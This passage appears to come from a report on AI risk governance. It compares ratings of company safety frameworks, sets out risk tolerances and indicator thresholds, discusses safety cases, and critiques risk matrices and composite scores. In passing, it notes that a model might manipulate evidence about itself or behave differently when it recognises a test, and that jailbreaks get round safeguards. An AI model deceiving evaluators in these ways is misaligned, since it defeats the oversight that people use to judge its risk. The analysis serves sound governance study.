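xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the authors could compare the wording before and after. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. By August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this became "may notify".

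Google DeepMind made its thresholds harder to check between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. Version 2.0 described a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 kept "substantially" but dropped the figure and the dates. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

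Companies can also narrow the set of risks their frameworks cover. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the April 2025 version no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

Shorter or vaguer text doesn't prove that a company has become less careful, since it may have found that an old threshold was badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues complain that xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or weakened their commitments. They contrast this with Anthropic, which explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral promise to pause. The explanation makes the decision easier to judge, even though Anthropic is no longer bound by the promise.

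### Who can stop a release

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to release a model, the strongest result for any part of decision-making. They are much worse at assigning someone to raise objections.

The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, and its description left unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy still has the officer both approve decisions about models and oversee compliance with the policy. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, which in other industries checks that staff follow the company's own procedures. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but it was unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks themselves or only the paperwork.

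Final authority usually rests with the executives who also answer for the company's commercial results. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decision, and the board can reverse it. Only Naver, a South Korean internet company, matched OpenAI's score on board oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the risk officer decide together. Version 3.4 of its framework gives the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, each a veto in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are already making the world riskier.

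### A second rating

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers far more than safety frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing.

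Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains. On its scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0, no company scored above a C+.

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall |
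|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two ratings put these companies in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for spelling out how a catastrophe might unfold, while the institute's experts faulted it for defining the relevant risks narrowly. Both groups found that companies rarely quantify their thresholds or give independent people any power over decisions.

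This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute graded frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI had gathered, although its own experts did the grading. The versions also differed. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, while the institute's evidence ran into June 2026.

The institute's experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all later weakened or dropped their commitments to pause on their own, and one expert blamed Anthropic's change for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Anthropic still received the best grade for its framework because the experts found it the most detailed. An average grade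 can stay high even when a company drops a commitment that matters more than most of the others.

### How far to trust the scores

Neither rating can show how a company behaves when it is deciding whether to release a model. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company can score well by promising an audit even if it then hires a poor auditor. A careful company that publishes little scores badly. xAI released Grok 4 without the report on evaluation results that its framework had led readers to expect.

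The Future of Life Institute's ratings cover more of what companies actually do. It found, for instance, that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, which a framework alone would not reveal. Its experts also thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former insider from criticising it. Even so, the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Two of its 37 indicators provide little information about safety practice: whether a company answered the institute's survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

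Both ratings also depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can dispute individual scores. On halting development, for example, they gave 50% to OpenAI, which commits to "halt further development" at critical thresholds, and also to xAI for its "may temporarily" clause, although under their own rules, discretionary wording lowers a score. Such choices can change the ranking. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would add 25/65 ≈ 0.4 points to a company's total, so three such changes would eliminate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. The gap between 34% and 8% is much more reliable.

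The scorers reviewed each other's work until few disagreements remained. That makes the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show that a separate team would reach the same scores, which is the second condition for an operational framework. The institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

Aviation and nuclear power set a demanding standard for AI developers. Engineers in those industries know what their machines are for and have learned from decades of accidents, whereas AI developers are trying to anticipate harms that have never happened. Stelling and colleagues accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that some of the methods it calls for may not exist yet. But they argue that AI may need more foresight than those industries did, because some accidents could be too large or too permanent to learn from. Their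 argument is strongest for governance, because a company can appoint an internal auditor without a mature science of AI risk. It may well need that science to prove that its safeguards keep the chance of a catastrophe below a given figure.

### The companies' case for flexibility

Anthropic gives two reasons for avoiding rigid commitments. It says that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will reveal a dangerous model, or which safeguards will be enough, so a company that fixed its tests years ahead might be bound to the wrong ones. It also argues that pausing alone could backfire, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage.

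Stelling and colleagues answer that it depends on what a framework is for. If a company uses it to develop its own methods, loose wording and frequent revisions may be appropriate. If regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, they need to be able to tell when the company has broken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose should take priority, but they find that current frameworks are better suited to developing methods. Lawmakers, however, have increasingly relied on them to hold companies accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

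Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to let a company change its tests, but a much weaker one for not stating who can block a release or for changing a threshold without explanation. Stelling and colleagues suggest publishing a log of changes and the reasons for them, and note that outside audits can provide some accountability where firm promises would be premature. Anthropic's argument about competitors is harder to answer, because better science would not remove the pressure to keep up. But the argument supports common rules for all developers, as Anthropic itself says, more than letting each company decide when its own promises apply.

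Some companies have begun to write separate documents for the two purposes. Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 and says it will use such documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its main policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers matters such as incident response, reporting and responsibility for risk. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's main policy because it was more comprehensive, so a regulator can't use their scores to judge how firm the promises in the compliance document are.

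## Setting acceptable risk and tying it to a decision

Company safety frameworks scored poorly on risk tolerance because most companies never state a figure for how much risk they will accept. Without one, nobody can work out how strict a threshold must be or how good the safeguards behind it must be. Aviation and nuclear power regulators set their figures decades ago, and engineers design to them.

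### How aviation and nuclear power state a tolerance

In guidance from 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that each "catastrophic" failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A failure is catastrophic if it would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts the limit to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

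Aviation regulators derived the figure from the overall accident rate. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that risk, which is one in a billion per flight hour. An engineer can therefore check the rudder against the limit without knowing the risk from the other systems.

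The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risks that people already live with. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of a prompt death from other accidents. Accidents of all kinds then killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit is about one death a year per two million people. Nobody can measure that at a power plant, so the NRC also uses an engineering target of less than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have about one such accident a century on average.

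Both regulators decided how much harm is acceptable and turned that decision into a number engineers could use. AI developers mostly describe risk in words. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". These labels show that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much, or how far it could grow before the company would stop.

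### From a tolerance to an if-then rule

Campos and colleagues, whose proposal supplied the criteria that SaferAI later used to grade company frameworks, want developers to state their risk tolerance as the probability of a given harm over a given period. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and give its probability instead. One example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This tolerance would be extremely lax by aviation standards, but it is specific enough to debate.

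Because a developer can't observe that probability directly, it needs two kinds of indicator that it can measure. A key risk indicator (KRI) tracks the level of danger. It is usually a model's score on dangerous tasks, but it can also be something outside the company, such as how often criminals use language models. A key control indicator (KCI) tracks how well the safeguards work. Examples are the number of users each month who get round a model's safeguards (called jailbreaking) and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft.

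The developer sets thresholds for these indicators in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the developer pauses development until it does. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the risk threshold is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Any model that scores this high needs a specified level of security, which is meant to keep the yearly chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

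To justify that pairing, the developer needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with an estimated probability for each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Unlike most AI benchmarks, a test made of those tasks would be tied to a real-world outcome. Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks this way is still difficult.

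### An example with cyberattacks

As an example with invented figures, suppose criminals use a model in 50 serious cyberattack attempts a year. Without safeguards, each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding because of the model's help, so the expected number of extra successful attacks is 50 × 0.02 = 1 a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, or one attack a century, the safeguards have to stop 99% of these extra attacks.

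Any two of these quantities determine the third. If the best available safeguards stop only 95%, the developer can meet the tolerance only with a weaker model that makes at most 0.4% of attempts succeed, since 50 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.01. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious harms and can mainly control how capable their models are. If criminals double their attempts to 100, the safeguards have to stop 99.5% even though the model hasn't changed, so a developer also needs to watch indicators outside the company.

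The 2% is the hardest figure to estimate. The table shows what happens if the true value is ten times lower or higher.

| Chance that the model makes an attempt succeed | Extra successful attacks a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop | Attacks a year if they stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.005 |
| 2% | 1 | 99% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 10 | 99.9% | 0.5 |

Now suppose another developer, without any risk model, writes a rule that if an AI model scores 60% on a hacking test, its safeguards must stop 95% of attacks. Neither the developer nor an auditor can tell whether the remaining risk is half the tolerance or fifty times it, even though the rule looks operational because anyone can observe the score and it triggers a definite action. The precision of the 60% and 95% figures doesn't show that either is set at the right level.

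A cautious developer could require 99.9%, which meets the tolerance across the whole range, but proving it takes a lot of testing. A tester who tries to get past the safeguards 30 times and always fails can be about 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 90% of such attempts. Showing 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 failures in a row, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. Even then, the tests have to resemble what real attackers would try. Studying the attacks more closely may take less effort, since evidence that the model helps with no more than 2% of them would cut the testing tenfold.

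An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose one set of safeguards stops 99% of attempts, with each failure independent of the others, and another stops every attempt for 99 years and then none for a year. Both leave the same expected number of attacks over the century. The sudden, complete failure is realistic because someone who finds a way round a model's safeguards can publish it for other attackers to use. A developer concerned about several attacks in the same year would need a separate limit on that risk.

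### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold can be set on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, or on the risk itself. Computing power is the easiest to measure, because a developer can count the operations and predict the total before training starts, and legislators have used it for this reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

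The same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy gives a hypothetical example in which training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and the new model would fall below SB 53's threshold. A count of training operations also misses gains made after training, for example from giving the model more time to reason or connecting it to other software. A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which developers have to assess their models than for deciding which models are safe.

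A capability threshold is more closely related to the danger, and a developer can test for it before release. But the test can miss an ability that the testers fail to draw out, and once models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show how far past the threshold they are. A capability threshold by itself also doesn't account for how many people will try to misuse the model or how well the safeguards will stop them, so its relation to harm depends on the risk model behind it.

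A risk threshold is defined in terms of the harm itself and accounts for attackers and safeguards. But before release, nobody can observe a risk of one attack per century, and a developer who wants to launch can bring the estimate below the threshold by changing one uncertain assumption. In the cyberattack example, the 2% assumption alone shifts the result by a factor of 100.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that a company use a risk threshold to set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions because it can evaluate them more reliably. Campos and colleagues' paired indicators follow the same logic. The company then has to update the capability thresholds when the attackers or safeguards change, or they will no longer match its risk tolerance.

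### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has become harder to apply as its models have improved. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that dramatically accelerate progress. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Most of the autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

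Later that month Anthropic rewrote its policy and put more weight on the pace of progress. The first wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, left readers unsure whether Anthropic meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. These can differ a great deal, because doubling the work that goes into research doesn't necessarily double the progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

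The April version compared the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research, which nobody can observe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the July version as using the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much as its baseline. Outsiders can at least look for that pace in past results. Anthropic still has to judge whether automation plausibly explains the increase, since more staff or computing power could also cause one.

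The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubled pace, and the difference mattered in November 2026. Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had done so. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because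 the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectation makes sense because it takes months of results to establish that progress has doubled, and during those months a company would already be moving at the faster pace with its old safeguards. But outsiders can't check what a company expects. Two honest forecasters could disagree by half a year about when the pace will double, and a company that preferred a later date could adopt the later forecast. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its forecasts in advance, each with a probability and a date, and by stating what probability counts as "expecting" a doubled pace.

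It is also unclear how much crossing the threshold changes. Alongside the threshold, the April version lists Anthropic's plans: ambitious research projects on security, logs of all critical AI development work that AI systems then search for problems, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with outside review. These projects are substantial, but most are defined by the work to be done and not by a level of protection to be reached. The stricter standard is in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, under which a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states, or malicious insiders with full access, could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. In the terms Campos and colleagues use, Anthropic has a risk indicator but hasn't bound itself to a matching threshold for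 its controls.

### Making the case for a release

The "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required operators of offshore oil platforms to prepare safety cases since the 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people in 1988.

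A safety case for the model in the cyberattack example would start from the claim that it will cause at most 0.01 extra successful attacks a year. The developer would then give evidence for smaller claims that together support this one: that criminals will make at most 50 attempts a year, that without safeguards the model would make at most 2% of them succeed, and that the safeguards will stop at least 99% of the harm. The developer would also have to show that nobody will steal the model's weights, because thieves can run their own copy without safeguards. Suppose the chance of theft is 1% a year and criminals would then use the stolen copy for the same 50 attempts. One of those attempts would be expected to succeed, so the risk of theft adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 expected attacks a year, which uses up the whole tolerance. Laying out the argument this way lets a reviewer find such a gap even if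 every test result is correct.

For a weak model, evidence that it can't do the dangerous task is enough to show that the risk is acceptable. Campos and colleagues expect that this will stop working once models can cause serious harm, and that developers will then need positive evidence that the models won't cause it. They note that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could provide high assurance of this for large language models. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that a model with dangerous goals could manipulate the evidence about itself.

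Someone also has to decide whether the case is good enough. Under Measure 8.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must define and assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets in detail:

- Risk ownership means managing the risk itself. In the example, the head of product might be responsible for keeping cyberattacks below the tolerance, and would have to delay the release if the safeguards stopped only 95%.
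- Risk support and monitoring means helping the owner and checking the work. A chief risk officer who doesn't run a product could track both indicators and challenge the owner's assumption of 2%.
- Risk assurance means finding out whether the process works. An internal auditor, with outside help where needed, could repeat a sample of the safeguard tests and report to the board.
- Risk oversight means supervising the whole arrangement, usually through a committee of the board.

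Providers must describe this allocation of responsibilities in their safety frameworks. Under Measure 8.2, they must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Keeping the roles separate matters most. Campos and colleagues argue against having the chief risk officer make risk decisions, as Anthropic's does, because the officer would then be checking their own work.

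Campos and colleagues recommend that developers choose the tolerance, build the risk model and set both thresholds before the final training run. If the head of product learns only a week before launch that the safeguards must stop 99%, there will be strong pressure to conclude that 95% is enough.

### Who should set the tolerance

Campos and colleagues point out that a developer with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly whenever it chooses its safeguards, though outsiders mostly can't tell what it is. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to publish an explicit tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

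In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, similarly argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator, and developers cooperate with it voluntarily. If the institute considers a model too dangerous and the developer disagrees, nothing guarantees that anyone will act on the institute's view.

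The committee's position is well founded in one respect. A company earns the revenue from a release while other people bear most of the harm if it goes wrong, so its own risk tolerance will tend to be too high. Companies acting separately also can't control the total risk. If ten developers each allow 0.01 successful attacks a year, society faces 0.1 a year, or one a decade, even if all ten stay within their limits. Somebody has to set the total and divide it among developers, as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 failure conditions, and no single company has the authority to do that.

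The arguments for letting companies decide are mostly practical. Companies know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks, while a legislature might take years. A national government also has limited reach. The committee acknowledges that companies outside British jurisdiction, in the United States and China, develop most of the leading models. A strict British risk tolerance might keep a model off the British market without reducing the risk that people elsewhere use it to attack British hospitals.

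These arguments apply more to the choice of tests than to the risk tolerance. Knowing a model well helps a developer estimate how many attacks it would enable, but gives the developer no special insight into how many the public should accept. The FAA sets the limit for catastrophic failures and leaves manufacturers to design the aircraft and show that it complies. A government could likewise set the limit for AI and let developers choose the indicators and safeguards, subject to independent checks. Anthropic accepts part of this. It thinks third parties should eventually determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence.

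No government has yet gone as far as the committee wants. At a hearing on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British Prime Minister set out four principles for AI: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and developing AI for good. Byrne, who chairs the committee, welcomed them as an echo of its report. None of them sets a limit on risk, and independent experts can't verify that a developer is managing its risks "effectively" until someone has decided how much risk may remain.

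### Harms that have never happened

All of this assumes that people can assign a probability to a catastrophe caused by AI. A sceptic can object that an event that has never happened has no frequency, so a figure such as 0.01 a year is only a guess that looks like a measurement. Worse, the figure may give a company an excuse to go ahead.

Nuclear engineers faced a milder form of this problem. Very few large reactors had suffered serious core damage when the NRC adopted its safety goals, so engineers could not estimate the risk just by counting accidents. Instead, they traced the sequences of failures that could lead to one, estimated how often each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined these estimates. The resulting probability expresses how strongly the evidence supports expecting an accident. It can be badly wrong, but other engineers can examine each step and correct it.

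Some AI risks allow a similar approach. Investigators can count attempted cyberattacks, and testers can measure how often safeguards fail. The least certain step in the example is how much the model helps, which experiments can still estimate. For some decisions, a wide range is enough. If the safeguards stop only 80% of attacks, they fall short at every value from 0.2% to 20%, so the developer can decide to hold the model back without knowing the true value.

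The sceptic's argument is stronger for loss of control. Nobody has a record of past attempts from which to estimate a rate, the system might behave differently because it recognises the test, and the worst outcome could be irreversible. Multiplying several guesses together doesn't produce a reliable number. Refusing to give a number doesn't solve the problem either, because the company still has to decide whether to release the model, and releasing it means accepting the risk, whatever its size.

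A company in that position can state its range of estimates and act on the pessimistic end, or set a capability limit well below the point where the harm becomes plausible. Either approach may delay models that would have turned out to be safe. How much delay to accept to guard against a danger nobody can measure is a question of values, which better estimates would narrow but not settle.

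## Scoring risks with matrices and composite scores

Estimating a probability, even as a wide range, takes data and expert time. An organisation with dozens of risks in its register rarely has enough of either, so its staff often rate them by judgement. They may place each risk in a matrix of likelihood and severity, mark a checklist on an ordered scale, or combine several ratings into a composite score.

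### Matrices and checklists

A rater using a matrix chooses a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and the cell where they meet gives the rating, often as a colour. Many organisations number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two chosen numbers. Suppose the employer with the hiring tool rates the penalty for career gaps 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives a score of 12. It rates a leak of applicants' data 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which gives 10, so it deals with the penalty first.

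These numbers are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A risk rated 4 for likelihood is more likely than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as likely. If each likelihood band stands for probabilities five times as high as the band below, the career-gap penalty is 25 times as likely as the leak. If each severity band is ten times as bad as the one below, the leak is 100 times as bad as the penalty. The leak's expected harm (likelihood times severity) is then four times the penalty's, although its score is lower.

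Checklists, such as the one Stelling and colleagues used for company frameworks, can have the same weakness when someone adds up the marks. Suppose an assessor marks four security controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A company with marks of 3, 3, 3 and 0 totals 9 and ranks above a company with four 2s, which totals 8, even if the missing control is the one that stops thieves from copying the model.

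### Cox's case against matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) noted that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to use risk matrices, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox found mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose its likelihood bands are 1–10% and 10–100%, and two risks share a severity band of $10–100 million. The first has a 9% chance of costing $90 million, an expected loss of $8.1 million. The second has an 11% chance of costing $11 million, an expected loss of $1.21 million. The matrix ranks the second higher because 11% falls in the upper likelihood band, although the first has an expected loss almost seven times as large. If removing either risk cost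 $2 million, a company that followed the matrix would spend that money to avoid an expected loss of $1.21 million instead of one of $8.1 million.

Narrower bands make such errors smaller but don't eliminate them. If the severity band covered only $10–20 million, the lower-ranked risk could be at most twice as large as the higher-ranked one.

Risks in the same cell can differ even more. In the upper cell of this example, the expected loss runs from $1 million (10% of $10 million) to $100 million, and every risk in between gets the same rating. Cox calls this range compression.

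Matrices perform worst when the likely harms are mild and the severe ones are rare. A simple matrix might have two bands on each axis, divided at a 50% probability and a $50 million loss. It rates a risk "low" if both values are in the lower bands and "medium" if one is in an upper band. Cox's criticism applies to a set of risks in which the percentage and the loss in millions always add up to 75. A 10% chance of losing $65 million is rated medium, with an expected loss of $6.5 million. A 40% chance of losing $35 million is rated low, with an expected loss of $14 million. Every low-rated risk in the set has a larger expected loss than every medium-rated one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox considers matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Many AI risks have a similar pattern. For example, a chatbot may make trivial mistakes thousands of times a day, while a catastrophe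 would be very rare.

*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains Cox's theorem on when a risk matrix's ranking agrees with the underlying numbers. A reasonable minimum is that every risk with the top rating should be larger than every risk with the bottom rating. A designer then can't give the top rating to any cell in the lowest likelihood band, because that band starts at zero and each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss. Rare catastrophes, the main subject of company safety frameworks, could therefore never get the top rating. An organisation can give every possible catastrophe the top rating anyway, but the rating then no longer means a larger expected loss.

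*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's work and argues that assessors should replace ordinal ratings with ranges of real values and probability distributions. Other researchers have kept the ratings and tried to find better ways to combine them.

### CORTEX, a composite score

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow et al., 2025) proposes a composite score for weaknesses in AI systems. It sorts them into 29 groups, such as discriminatory outcomes, using more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. Each group gets a likelihood (*L*) from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database compared with the other groups. It also gets an impact (*I*) from 1 to 5, based on the kind of harm, who is exposed and the legal consequences.

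The first step is to divide both ratings by 5, so that neither exceeds 1, and combine them:

*U* = 1 − e^(−*kLI*)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the curve rises, and Muhammad and colleagues use 3. They then add five other ratings, each between 0 and 1, with fixed weights:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

The table applies the formula to discriminatory outcomes in the employer's hiring tool. This group has the highest likelihood and impact (both 5), and the other values are those Muhammad and colleagues suggest for recruitment algorithms.

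| Component | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U*: likelihood and impact | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.3326 |
| *C*: sensitivity of the setting | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.1275 |
| *G*: level of oversight | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.1350 |
| *T*: technical exposure | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0750 |
| *E*: exposure through deployment, such as public access | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0800 |
| *R*: risk left after safeguards | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
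| Total | | 1.00 | 0.8626 |

A score of 0.85 or more is "Critical" and calls for immediate mitigation. The employer's repairs would hardly change the score. They cut the extra rejections from about 100 a year to about 10, but the likelihood rating is based on incidents elsewhere, and *R* is the only component designed to reflect safeguards. Even if *R* were zero, the score would fall only to 0.75, which is still "High".

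Because the formula adds its components, a weakness with zero likelihood still gets a substantial score. In an example from Muhammad and colleagues, a general-purpose chatbot scores 0.438 for two groups whose likelihood is zero. Its highest score is 0.770, so the scores for a harm that never happens and for the most frequent and severe harm differ by only a third of the scale.

The curve's designers wanted the most dangerous combinations to count disproportionately, but it flattens at the top, where a user most needs to tell severe risks apart. Raising the product of the original ratings from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

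A higher oversight rating (*G*) raises the risk score, so an organisation can look riskier after an external audit. An organisation with documented AI processes gets a *G* of roughly 0.8, and one that also has external audits gets roughly 0.95.

Incident reports give some support to the likelihood ratings, although Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that many incidents go unreported and that the database over-represents some regions and sectors. The weights have no such support; they say they chose them to reflect policy relevance, traceability and the maturity of controls, and they let users substitute their own. They report no test of whether systems with higher scores go on to cause more harm.

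They recalculated ten of the scores 1,000 times each, making small random changes to the inputs but keeping the weights fixed, and the results barely changed. If likelihood and impact counted for 0.70 and the other weights shrank in proportion, the chatbot's highest score would move from "High" to "Critical" and its lowest from "Low" to "Minimal".

### Repeatable rules

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tried to remove the assessor's discretion from most of the process. The assessor looks only in specified files and scores each security control from 0 to 3 against written descriptions. For example, the control on how often people can query a model scores 0 if there is no limit, 1 if the limit is fixed, 2 if each customer has a separate limit and 3 if the limit adapts to use.

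Software then rates how feasible each attack is, also from 0 to 3, using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. A defence is rated by its weakest control if it needs all of them, or by its strongest if they can replace each other. When a core defence against an attack is missing, the attack gets the maximum rating of 3, whereas in a total, strong marks elsewhere could make up for the missing one.

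Huang and colleagues also used a program to check whether strengthening a control could ever make an attack look more feasible, and it proved that this cannot happen. CORTEX lacks this guarantee, because an external audit can raise its risk score.

These rules always produce the same result from the same marks, but that result can still be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested three versions of the rules on five open-source projects. For each project, they multiplied the feasibility of each of 54 attacks by its impact and added up the results. They set the impact at 2 for every attack because they couldn't see how people used the projects, so the highest possible total was 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. Under the original rules, the totals ranged from 198 to 324. Under a stricter version, which treated every relevant control as essential, all five projects scored 324, and the scores stayed the same when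 the researchers assumed several controls were at full strength. These two versions are equally repeatable, but only the original produced different scores for different projects. Huang and colleagues accept that such rules reflect governance choices, not objective facts.

People still have to assign the marks. Two assessors independently marked 15 controls in each of two projects. They gave the same mark in 18 of the 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. The exception was vulnerability scanning in one project, which one assessor marked 0 and the other 2. Disagreements arose mainly where a project's documents described a practice without clear evidence that anyone enforced it.

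### Measuring agreement with kappa

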